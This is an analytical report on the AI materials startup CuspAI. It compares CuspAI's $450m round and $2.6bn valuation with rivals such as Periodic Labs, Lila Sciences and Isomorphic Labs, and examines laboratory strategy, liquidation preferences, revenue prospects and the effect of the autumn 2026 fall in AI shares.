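CuspAI's $450m round was large for an AI materials company but small compared with the biggest AI-for-science raises of 2026. Periodic Labs, its closest American rival, appears to have raised nearly twice as much in June, at almost three times the valuation. Isomorphic Labs, the London drug-design company, raised $5bn in November. No other European materials company has raised a round close to the size of CuspAI's.

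In the table, C marks a figure confirmed by the company or a law firm on the deal. R marks one from press reports or a data firm's estimate. A dash means there is no reliable information. The figures are the latest available in early December 2026, but those for Prometheus and XtalPi date from June.

| Company | Founded | Latest round | Lead investors | Valuation | Total raised | Field | Own laboratories? |
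|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuspAI | 2024 | $450m, July 2026 (C) | Kleiner Perkins, NEA | $2.6bn (C) | Over $650m (C) | Materials | Mostly partners' |
| Periodic Labs | 2025 | About $808m, June 2026 (R) | AMP | $7.5bn (R) | About $1.07bn (R) | Materials and physics | Yes |
| Lila Sciences | 2023 | $350m, October 2025 (C) | Braidwell, Collective Global | Over $1.3bn (C) | $550m (C) | Biology, chemistry and materials | Yes |
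| Radical AI | 2024 | $55m, July 2025 (R) | RTX Ventures | — | At least $55m (R) | Materials | Yes |
| Orbital Industries | — | $50m, May 2026 (R) | Plural | — | At least $50m (R) | Materials | — |
| Altrove; Dunia Innovations | — | Roughly $10m each, before 2026 (R) | — | — | — | Materials | Yes |
| Prometheus | 2025 | $12bn, June 2026 (R) | — | About $41bn (R) | At least $12bn (R) | Engineering | — |
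| Isomorphic Labs | 2021 | $5bn, November 2026 (C) | Greenoaks, Sequoia | About $50bn (R) | $7.7bn (R) | Drugs | — |
| XtalPi | 2015 | Publicly traded | Not applicable | About $2.5bn (R) | — | Drugs and materials | Yes |

### Periodic's unannounced round

Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led Google DeepMind's GNoME project, founded Periodic in 2025. Periodic raised a $300m seed round led by Andreessen Horowitz, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised the company. *Periodic Labs*, a company profile by Maini (2026) for Contrary Research, gives a post-money valuation of $1.3bn. The Next Web's June article on CuspAI understated both figures, putting the round at $200m and the valuation at $1bn.

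Jeff Bezos also invested in that seed round as an individual, according to Wilson Sonsini, so he has backed both of the best-funded AI materials startups as well as his own company, Prometheus.

Periodic doesn't seem to have announced a round since. In March 2026 it was reportedly in talks to raise $500m at a $7bn valuation, and the best evidence that it succeeded comes from Forge's *Periodic Labs IPO*. Forge runs a marketplace for shares in private companies and estimates their funding from certificates of incorporation, the documents in which American companies set out how many shares of each class they may issue. The estimate for June 2026 has three parts:

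| Class of share | Number | Price | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 18.0 million | $41.61 | $750m |
| Series A-2 | 1.1 million | $37.45 | $41m |
| Series A-1 | 1.2 million | $13.92 | $17m |

The two cheaper classes probably went to investors who put in money between the rounds in exchange for discounted shares later. The A-2 price is exactly 10% below the main one. The A-1 price is about a third of the main one, which matches a valuation of roughly $2.5bn, so those investors may have been promised that they would never pay a price based on a higher valuation.

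The certificate sets only the maximum number of shares, so Periodic could have sold fewer. Forge also puts the seed round at $260m, $40m less than announced, which suggests that its method can undercount. But the round very probably happened at about this size, because the $7.5bn valuation is close to the figure from the March talks and a company rarely creates 18 million shares at a precise price without a buyer.

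The same page also lists Lightspeed among Periodic's seed investors, which may help explain why the firm is absent from CuspAI's Series B. Venture firms usually try not to keep funding two direct competitors, so Lightspeed may have chosen Periodic. This is a guess, and Lightspeed could also have passed on CuspAI because of the price.

### The other uncertain figures

Lila Sciences wants to build what it calls "scientific superintelligence" by connecting AI models to automated laboratories. Its last confirmed round is more than a year old. Reuters' *AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025) reported that a $115m extension completed the $350m Series A. Goodwin (2025), Lila's law firm, names the lead investors.

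Lila's $1.3bn valuation is probably badly out of date. According to Sacra's *Lila Sciences*, the company was in talks in June 2026 to raise about $2bn at a pre-money valuation of roughly $8.5bn, with the Californian public pension fund CalPERS and Nvidia's venture arm as the main investors. The terms weren't final, and Lila doesn't appear to have announced that the round has closed. If the round closed on those terms, Lila would be worth about $10.5bn, more than Periodic and four times as much as CuspAI.

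Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced its $5bn round on 17 November without disclosing a valuation. Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*, cites an earlier Bloomberg report of about $50bn. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) gives a total of $7.7bn raised, adding this round to those of March 2025 ($600m) and May 2026 ($2.1bn). The UK's Sovereign AI fund invested in both the May and November rounds.

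The Next Web reports a valuation of about $41bn for Prometheus, and other press reports in June put the round at $12bn. It's unclear whether the $12bn includes the $6.2bn that Prometheus reportedly had when it first made the news in November 2025. If it doesn't, the total is about $18bn.

The smaller materials companies have published much less. *Orbital Industries, startup using AI to discover exotic new materials* (Kahn, 2026) reported Orbital's $50m Series B, and Tech Times' *Orbital Industries Raises $50M to Use AI for Discovering Exotic New Materials* (2026) names Plural as the lead investor. The Next Web names Altrove, in Paris, and Dunia Innovations, in Berlin, as CuspAI's European rivals. Even if both have raised several times the amounts in the table, their funding is still tiny compared with CuspAI's.

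### Why the companies are only partly comparable

Periodic is the only company in the table that closely matches CuspAI in both field and scale. The others differ in what they sell or in how investors valued them.

Isomorphic designs drugs, and pharmaceutical companies often buy the rights to a promising molecule years before anyone knows whether it works, with further payments as it passes each trial. If a regulator approves the drug, patents usually protect it from copies for years, and patients may have no alternative. A new material has to compete from the start with whatever a factory already uses, and the factory's owner will mostly care about cost. Investors can therefore pay more for a drug design company than for a materials company at the same technical stage.

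Isomorphic is also much further along commercially, with more than 20 drug programmes under way and partners including Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson. But like CuspAI, it has had trouble getting from the computer to a physical test. Dina reports that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January that the first clinical trials should begin by the end of 2026, but declined in November to give an updated target. No regulator has yet approved an AI-designed drug.

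The round closest to CuspAI's in size and timing was a $400m Series C raised by Chai Discovery, a drug company. Dotson (2026) covered it in *Chai Discovery nabs $400M Series C as AI-designed antibodies reach Big Pharma*, six days before CuspAI confirmed its own round.

Prometheus is building engineering tools rather than materials. Its valuation depends partly on Bezos, who can keep funding the company if other investors lose interest. CuspAI's investors can't count on a similar backer.

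XtalPi's $2.5bn valuation comes from trading on the Hong Kong stock exchange, where anyone can buy or sell its shares, and the company has to publish its accounts. CuspAI negotiated its $2.6bn valuation with two lead investors, who were among the people most enthusiastic about the company. Investors who thought that was far too high didn't take part, and they had no easy way to bet against it.

Two other listed companies suggest how much this can matter. Maini compares Periodic with Recursion Pharmaceuticals, an AI drug company, and Schrödinger, which sells software for simulating molecules. In June 2026 Recursion's market value was $1.7bn, about 26 times its revenue of $66m over the previous year. Schrödinger's was $1.1bn, about four times its 2025 revenue of $256m. CuspAI's $2.6bn valuation is higher than either. Private investors may be right to expect faster growth from CuspAI, but public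 investors have heard the same promise from several AI drug companies and have become much harder to convince.

A private company's valuation can also come from the sale of a very small stake. *Astromech raised $20mn at a $3.8bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) describes a biology startup that uses evolutionary data to predict how living things fail. Its investors bought about half a percent of the company. Astromech has a higher valuation than CuspAI, but investors put over 20 times as much money into CuspAI. I trust CuspAI's valuation more because its investors bought about a sixth of the company.

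### Owned laboratories or partners' laboratories

CuspAI differs from its American rivals mainly in who does the experiments. Periodic, Lila and Radical AI run their own automated laboratories, while CuspAI relies mostly on its partners' laboratories, although it now plans to pay for some of that work.

#### How Periodic's laboratory works

Periodic began with powder synthesis, which is one of the simplest ways to make a new solid. A robot mixes powders of known materials in chosen proportions, and a furnace heats them until they react. Cubuk has compared the skill required to that of the robots that make coffee in airports. The method is cheap and covers a large share of solid materials, including many magnets and superconductors. (A superconductor carries current with no resistance. Periodic's long-term aim is to find one that works at much higher temperatures than those known today.)

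Periodic's AI model reads the scientific literature and uses simulations to choose candidates. The laboratory makes and measures the best ones. Periodic then trains the model on the results and repeats the process. Fedus had used a similar method at OpenAI, where the feedback came from people instead of a laboratory. They compared pairs of ChatGPT's answers, and the model learned to produce the kind they preferred.

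In 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview, Fedus explains that human preferences are a good guide to style but a poor guide to correctness. AI improved quickly at programming because a computer can check whether code works, and at mathematics because software can check a proof. No similar check exists for whether an alloy will crack when heated, so someone has to test it physically.

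#### What Periodic gains

The largest gain is better data. Fedus gives several reasons why published experiments are poor training data. Two research groups can do the same experiment and reach different conclusions. Papers leave out important details and rarely include failures. Maini gives the example of formation enthalpy, the energy change when elements combine into a compound. The published values are so inconsistent that a model trained on them can't reliably predict the next one.

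A company with its own laboratory can record every attempt in the same way. Periodic wants to know what the scientist expected, exactly what happened and what the result was. It tried having its scientists wear cameras while they worked, but they didn't like this, so they now record voice notes and upload their notebooks.

CuspAI will find this harder because the 15 laboratories in its Foundry have their own instruments, habits and ways of keeping records, and their scientists have other work to do. A university group might reasonably refuse to log every failed reaction in the format that CuspAI's software needs. If CuspAI can't persuade the laboratories to do so, it may have more measurements than Periodic but learn less from each one.

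Periodic can also move faster because it never has to wait for time on a partner's machine. It keeps all the rights to any material it discovers and makes itself, though it would presumably have to share some of those rights in customer projects.

#### What it costs

Periodic has to pay for its own laboratory whether or not the research produces results. Maini considers this one of the company's main risks, since several years without a clear result would make each new round harder to raise.

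CuspAI could clearly afford the initial cost of at least one laboratory of its own. Bloomberg's *Medra Raises $52 Million to Speed Drug Discovery With AI Robots* (2025) describes a startup that raised $52m to build what it says will be one of the largest autonomous laboratories in the United States. Radical AI set up its laboratories in Brooklyn with a seed round of about the same size. At that price, CuspAI's $450m would pay for eight laboratories, though it might get fewer because Medra's is for biology and equipment for making chips can cost far more.

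Narrowness is the more serious drawback. Powder synthesis is of little use for making the porous frameworks that CuspAI designed for carbon capture, which chemists usually make in a solvent, or the thin films in a chip. Periodic will need different machines and experts for each. Radical AI has a similar limitation, as its early work is on alloys for hypersonic flight under a US Air Force contract. CuspAI can take on a water-treatment project one month and a chip project the next, and send each to people who have worked on such materials for years.

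Partners also know about practical limits that are hard to discover in a robotic laboratory. A chemicals company can tell CuspAI early that a promising ingredient is too expensive or that its factory can't handle a certain solvent. Without that advice, a startup with a fast laboratory could spend a year perfecting a material that nobody would manufacture.

Building a laboratory also doesn't immediately remove the human bottleneck. Periodic's scientists were soon producing more data than they could understand, according to Fedus. In September 2026 the company released its first model, Periodic Neon, which interprets X-ray measurements of new crystals and outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's own benchmark. Errors in reading such measurements undermined the A-Lab's results in 2023.

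#### Which approach suits CuspAI?

| | Own laboratory | Partners' laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | High | Low |
| Range of materials | Narrow at first | Wide |
| Quality of data | Consistent, includes failures | Depends on each partner |
| Speed | No waiting | Depends on access |
| Rights to a discovery | Company can keep them all | Company shares them |
| Knowledge of manufacturing | Has to hire it | Comes with industrial partners |

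CuspAI's weakest point is that it has made very few of the materials it has designed, and a laboratory of its own would be the most direct way to fix that, even though working with partners makes sense for a company that mainly serves other companies' projects. A single laboratory for one kind of chip material, alongside the Foundry, would be enough to give CuspAI hundreds of consistent results in one area and let it show that its predictions were improving.

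There isn't yet good evidence that owning a laboratory leads to better materials. Periodic has customers in the semiconductor industry and was earning revenue by March 2026, but it hasn't announced a breakthrough material. Maini attributes Periodic's higher valuation to early commercial progress. Investors pay more for Periodic partly because of its laboratory, but Fedus and the researchers who followed him from the large AI companies may matter just as much to them.

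The two companies have almost the same number of employees. Periodic has 64, according to Maini, and The Next Web reported about 65 for CuspAI in June. Periodic is valued at $117m per employee and CuspAI at $40m, so headcount doesn't explain the difference in valuation.

### Two ratios

The first ratio divides a company's valuation by all the money it has raised. A ratio of 4 means investors value the company at $4 for every dollar it has raised. The second ratio is the share of the company that investors bought in the latest round. The table treats each valuation as post-money unless the source specifies otherwise.

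| Company | Valuation ÷ total raised | Share sold in the latest round |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic Labs | 7.0 | 11% |
| Isomorphic Labs | 6.5 | 10% |
| CuspAI | 4.0 | 17% |
| Prometheus | 3.4 at most | 29% |
| Lila Sciences, October 2025 | 2.4 | 27% |
| Lila Sciences, if the June terms held | 4.1 | 19% |

CuspAI is in the middle on both measures. Periodic and Isomorphic got better terms, raising more money for a smaller share of the company. Prometheus sold the largest share, which isn't surprising for a new company seeking $12bn.

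A high value for the first ratio can mean that a company has used its money well, or just that investors have become more excited since it last raised money. The ratio also makes companies that raise a lot at once look worse, because the new cash increases both numbers and pulls the ratio towards 1.

CuspAI's ratio of valuation to total funding is still 4.0, as it was after its Series A, because both have grown about five-fold since then. Periodic's ratio rose from 4.3 to 7.0 over roughly the same period.

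The changes in valuation are more revealing when put side by side:

| Company | Autumn 2025 | Summer 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuspAI | $520m | $2.6bn | 5.0 times |
| Periodic Labs | $1.3bn | $7.5bn | 5.8 times |
| Lila Sciences | $1.3bn | $10.5bn (in talks) | 8 times |

Part of each increase in valuation is the new cash itself. Periodic's share price, for example, rose less than its valuation, increasing 4.7 times from $8.78 to $41.61. Still, all three companies' valuations rose at least five-fold within about nine months, even though their methods, customers and amounts of evidence differ. The most likely reason is that investors became much keener on the whole field. CuspAI's own progress probably determined whether it could raise money on these terms at all, but it explains less of the five-fold increase than it might seem to.

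A company with a flat valuation would be less likely to raise a large round or make the news, so the table probably overstates how much valuations have risen across the field. CuspAI's increase was the smallest of the three.

### Where CuspAI ranks

These rankings count each company once, by its latest completed round and its latest valuation, among the companies named in this section.

| Group | By size of round | By valuation |
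|---|---|---|
| AI materials companies | 2nd | 2nd |
| European AI materials companies | 1st | 1st |
| European AI-for-science companies | 2nd | 2nd |
| All AI-for-science companies | 4th | 5th |

Among materials companies, CuspAI is second to Periodic in both round size and valuation. If only officially announced rounds count, CuspAI's is the largest, ahead of Lila's $350m and Periodic's $300m seed. Materials are only part of Lila's work, but if it counts as a materials company and its June talks led to a deal, CuspAI drops to third on both measures. XtalPi's valuation is also very close to CuspAI's, and a rise of about 4% in its share price since June would have made them equal.

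CuspAI's lead among materials companies is much wider in Europe, where its round was nine times the size of the next largest, Orbital's. Across all European AI-for-science companies, only Isomorphic is ahead of CuspAI, with a round 11 times as large and a reported valuation about 19 times as high.

Across AI for science, Prometheus, Isomorphic and Periodic all raised more than CuspAI, and those three and Astromech have higher valuations. CuspAI could rank lower on both measures in a complete list, which would include more drug companies. For example, Xaira Therapeutics launched in 2024 with over $1bn.

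## What does a $2.6bn valuation mean, and what would justify it?

The $2.6bn valuation very probably includes the $450m of new money, and it probably overstates the total value of CuspAI's shares. For the Series B investors to triple their money, CuspAI would have to be worth about $9.75bn, which would take yearly revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. CuspAI hasn't published its revenue, but it is almost certainly far below that.

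### Before or after the new money?

Two reports describe the $2.6bn valuation as post-money. 中财网's *贝索斯与英国政府4.5亿投资CuspAI AI材料研发* (2026) is a Chinese financial news story from the day of the announcement. New Market Pitch's *Is CuspAI really worth $2.6B?* (2026) is a market-research firm's analysis of the June figure, which it attributes to the Financial Times. Both reports are second-hand, and the notice from Latham & Watkins doesn't specify whether the valuation is pre-money or post-money. But companies usually announce the post-money figure because it is higher.

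| | If $2.6bn is post-money | If $2.6bn is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the round | $2.15bn | $2.6bn |
| Value after the round | $2.6bn | $3.05bn |
| Share bought by the new money | 17.3% | 14.8% |

The calculations below use the post-money version.

### The share price rose less than five-fold

CuspAI's valuation rose five-fold from $520m in September 2025, but $450m of the new figure is cash from this round. Without that cash, the company was valued at $2.15bn, so an existing share was worth about 4.1 times as much as it was just after the previous round.

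Even that is too high if CuspAI sold shares between the two rounds, because the $2.15bn is then split among more shares. It probably did, because 凤凰网's *估值暴涨400%！AI材料独角兽融资27亿，贝索斯投了* (2026), which retells the Financial Times story, puts earlier funding above $220m, about $90m more than CuspAI had announced.

| What happened between the rounds | Rise in share price |
|---|---|
| No new shares | 4.1 times |
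| $90m of shares sold at the Series A price | 3.5 times |
| $90m of shares sold at an $800m post-money valuation | 3.7 times |

The last row is the most realistic because it uses the reported valuation of the Series A extension. On the same assumptions, shares bought in the extension were worth 2.7 times their purchase price on paper by July. Any new shares CuspAI set aside for future staff would lower all these figures slightly.

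### What preferred shares do

Founders and staff usually hold ordinary shares or options to buy them. Venture investors usually get preferred shares, which come with a liquidation preference. This gives them the right to take a fixed amount from a sale, most commonly what they paid, before ordinary shareholders get anything. They can instead convert to ordinary shares and take their percentage of the sale price, so they choose whichever is worth more.

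CuspAI hasn't announced its terms, though its articles of association, which British companies have to file publicly, should set them out. Suppose the Series B investors can take their $450m back before anyone else, and ignore the preferences of earlier investors:

| CuspAI sells for | Series B investors get | Everyone else gets | Everyone else would get if all shares were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
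| $300m | $300m | Nothing | $248m |
| $1bn | $450m | $550m | $827m |
| $2.6bn | $450m | $2.15bn | $2.15bn |
| $5bn | $865m | $4.13bn | $4.13bn |

If CuspAI is sold for less than $2.6bn, the preference moves money from the other shareholders to the new investors. At a higher price, the new investors would convert to common shares and the preference would make no difference. If the earlier investors have the same right, the founders and staff would get nothing from a sale at about $670m or less.

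A Series B share is worth more than an ordinary share because it pays the same in a good sale and more in a bad one. But the headline valuation counts every share at the Series B price.

### How large is the gap?

In October 2014, for example, the payments company Square sold 9.7 million preferred shares at $15.46 each. Multiplying that price by its 388 million shares and options gave the $6bn valuation reported in the press. But Square had promised the buyers at least $15.46 a share in a sale and $18.56 in a stock market flotation, ahead of all other shareholders. It floated 13 months later at $9 a share, and those buyers received $93m of extra shares to make up the difference, a protection that holders of ordinary shares did not have.

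*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017), a study of highly valued startups, uses this case in its working-paper version. It estimates that Square was worth $2.2bn when the press was reporting $6bn.

Their method works backwards from the price of the newest shares, which they assume is fair. They model the company's value as rising or falling at random until the company is sold, goes public or closes. For each possible outcome, they use the company's legal filings to work out what each class of share would receive. They then find the starting value of the company at which the newest shares are worth what the investors paid.

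For a typical company that raises $100m at a $1bn post-money valuation, the answer is $771m, so the headline is 30% too high. The gap depends heavily on the terms:

| Newest shares | Headline above fair value |
|---|---|
| Standard terms: money back in a sale, equal rank with earlier investors | 30% |
| Paid before earlier investors | 36% |
| Money back in a flotation too | 56% |
| Twice the money back in a sale | 94% |
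| Standard terms, but a $400m round | 14% |

The published version, *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020), covers 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1bn. On average, the reported valuation was 48% above fair value, and 65 of the companies had a fair value below $1bn.

CuspAI sold 17% of the company, between the 10% and 40% in the standard examples. If the terms were standard, the headline valuation might be 20% to 30% too high, which would make the whole company worth $2.0bn to $2.2bn. The study's 48% average would give about $1.8bn, but that average includes companies that had to offer investors unusually generous protection. CuspAI probably didn't have to, since its round was still growing in the last few weeks.

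These estimates all assume that the Series B investors paid a fair price for their own shares. If they overpaid, the company is worth even less.

The gap matters most to CuspAI's staff. Gornall and Strebulaev found that headline prices overvalued ordinary shares by 56% on average, which would make an ordinary share priced at $10 worth about $6.40. An employee who values their options at the Series B price could get much less than they expect.

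### What do the accounts show?

According to Companies House, CuspAI's first accounts run to March 2025, before most of its partnerships began. British companies that qualify as small can also leave the profit and loss account out of their public filing. CuspAI had about 25 staff in March 2025, so it very probably qualified. It may qualify again for the year to March 2026, and its next accounts would then show its average headcount and cash, but not its revenue.

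Sun reported contracts worth tens of millions of dollars by the time of the Series A extension. As a rough estimate, if they came to $30m over three years, CuspAI would earn about $10m a year, and the Series B investors would have paid about 260 times annual revenue. The data sites that New Market Pitch cites put revenue at $3.8m and $7.5m. Those figures are also guesses, but they are of the same order of magnitude.

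Growth is more encouraging. New Market Pitch quotes CuspAI as saying that the value of its contracts grew 20-fold in 21 months. If they ended at $30m, they started at $1.5m, and 20-fold growth is much easier from $1.5m than from $30m.

PhysicsX, a London company that makes AI software for engineers, is a useful comparison. According to New Market Pitch, it raised money in June at a valuation of about $2.4bn and expects revenue of nearly $50m this year, so investors valued it at about 48 times expected revenue.

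### How CuspAI could earn money

| Source of income | When the money arrives | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Project fees | During the project | Each project needs CuspAI's scientists |
| Software fees | Every year | Small market, with free and bundled alternatives |
| Royalties and milestone payments | When the customer develops or sells the material | Slow, and a small share of sales |
| Its own materials | When CuspAI licenses or sells them | CuspAI pays for the failures |

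CuspAI currently charges for software access and custom projects, according to Sacra, and its scientists work closely with each customer. This brings in money early, but costs rise with sales. If CuspAI earned $500,000 in revenue per employee, it would need 650 people to reach $325m a year, ten times as many as it had in June.

Software would be more profitable, but the market is small. New Market Pitch cites two estimates that put the whole market for materials data software at about $400m in 2030. CuspAI would need most of that market to earn $325m.

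Royalties have no such ceiling, but each one may be modest. A 5% royalty on a material with sales of $500m a year would bring in $25m a year, so CuspAI would need 13 such materials to earn $325m. It could keep more of the sales from its own materials, but Edwards told Kahn in 2025 that the company had put partners' projects first because they had clear problems and a clear route to market.

### New chip materials take years to adopt

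CuspAI's move into chips makes large royalties more plausible but slower to arrive. A supplier first has to learn to lay the material down as a thin, even film without damaging the rest of the chip. The chipmaker then builds test circuits, runs them hot to estimate how long they will last, and checks that the material doesn't contaminate machines used for other steps. Someone also has to produce the ingredients in bulk at very high purity. Chipmakers dislike changing a process that works, so a new material often waits for the next generation of chips.

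Intel announced in November 2003 that it had found a replacement for the silicon dioxide that insulated part of its transistors. It shipped the first chips with the hafnium-based replacement four years later. Intel had its own factories and an urgent need, and hafnium oxide was already a well-known compound.

If CuspAI finds a good chip material in 2027, it will therefore probably earn little from sales of it before the early 2030s. Other products, such as coolants, could be quicker because they don't have to survive the manufacture of a chip. Geetika Gupta of Nvidia told Bloomberg, in the story reprinted by The Star, that demand for new materials extends to energy storage and data centre cooling.

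### What would triple the investors' money?

Suppose the Series B investors want three times their $450m, or $1.35bn. CuspAI will probably sell more shares before they can cash out, so assume that later rounds dilute their stake by 20%:

stake at exit = 17.3% × 0.8 = 13.8%

value needed = $1.35bn ÷ 13.8% = about $9.75bn

The revenue this requires depends on what multiple of revenue buyers will then pay. At 30 times revenue, a price for a company still growing very fast, CuspAI would need $325m a year. At 10 times, it would need $975m, and at four times, where Schrödinger was trading in June, $2.4bn.

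If CuspAI's revenue is now $10m and the investors wait seven years, revenue would have to grow 64% a year to reach $325m, or 92% a year to reach $975m. A few software companies have grown that fast for that long, but unlike CuspAI, they didn't have to wait for a factory to test each product.

Tripling is also a fairly low target for such a risky investment, since over seven years it is a return of about 17% a year, and only if the company succeeds. If CuspAI either reaches $9.75bn or becomes worthless, the chance of success would have to be about 65% for the investors to expect even 10% a year on average. If the chance is one in five, a successful CuspAI would have to be worth about $32bn to give the same expected return. The preference makes this calculation a little too pessimistic, since the investors would recover something from a mediocre sale, but they must be hoping for much more than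 $9.75bn.

### The cases for and against the price

The investors can reasonably argue that CuspAI should be valued on its chance of finding several very valuable materials, not on its current revenue. It can look for them in many industries with much of the same software. Edwards told Kahn that the time from a customer's request to a new material might fall from six months to one or two months within two years. If so, the same staff could run three to six times as many projects.

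The lead investors also know more than outsiders. Tretikov and colleagues call the round one of NEA's "highest-conviction" repeat investments, and NEA has been able to follow the company from the inside since 2025. The lead investors also have some protection, because the $450m was still in the bank when the round closed. If CuspAI failed early, whatever was left would probably go to its preferred shareholders first.

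Sceptics argue that CuspAI has proved little. It has no known product in use, and eWeek notes that the Kemira project doesn't show how long the materials would last, what they would cost to make or whether regulators would accept them. Sacra adds that CuspAI depends on a few long projects, so one setback could noticeably reduce its income.

Competition could also keep CuspAI's fees down. Microsoft offers materials design tools through a cloud service that many large companies already use. Citrine Informatics, an older American company, already manages research data for manufacturers, which may prefer to buy new features from a supplier they know. CuspAI would then have to justify its premium by delivering better materials rather than by selling access to a model.

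The sceptics have the better evidence today, and project fees alone are unlikely to justify $2.6bn. The valuation makes sense only if CuspAI has a fair chance of owning a meaningful share of some very successful materials. New Market Pitch similarly calls it "aggressive but plausible". The most useful new evidence would be a contract that pays royalties, a second, larger order from an existing customer, or a chip material that performs well in a manufacturer's own tests.

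### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Shares in AI and chip companies fell sharply a few months after the round. An index of American chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the worst day, 5 November, to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and possible limits on data centre construction.

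None of this shows that the investors made a mistake in July, given what they knew. The Nasdaq reached a record in October, so at least some of the later fall only reversed gains made since the round. Private investors were also still interested in AI for science, as Isomorphic Labs announced its $5bn round on 17 November.

But $2.6bn is now an old price, and nobody has to update it until CuspAI sells shares again, even if buyers would pay less. If investors now value such companies a quarter lower, CuspAI would be worth about $1.95bn. That figure is only an illustration, because chip stocks are a poor guide to the value of a startup with almost no sales.

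CuspAI can wait for a recovery if the Series B money lasts about three years. If it had to raise money at a lower price, the founders and staff would bear more of the loss, because the terms of preferred shares often compensate earlier investors with extra shares.

A longer slump would do more damage. Chipmakers might cut their research budgets just as CuspAI is trying to win contracts from them, though falling share prices don't necessarily mean falling orders. Lower valuations would also make the investors' target harder to reach. If buyers would pay only 22.5 times revenue instead of 30, CuspAI would need annual revenue of $433m instead of $325m to be worth $9.75bn.
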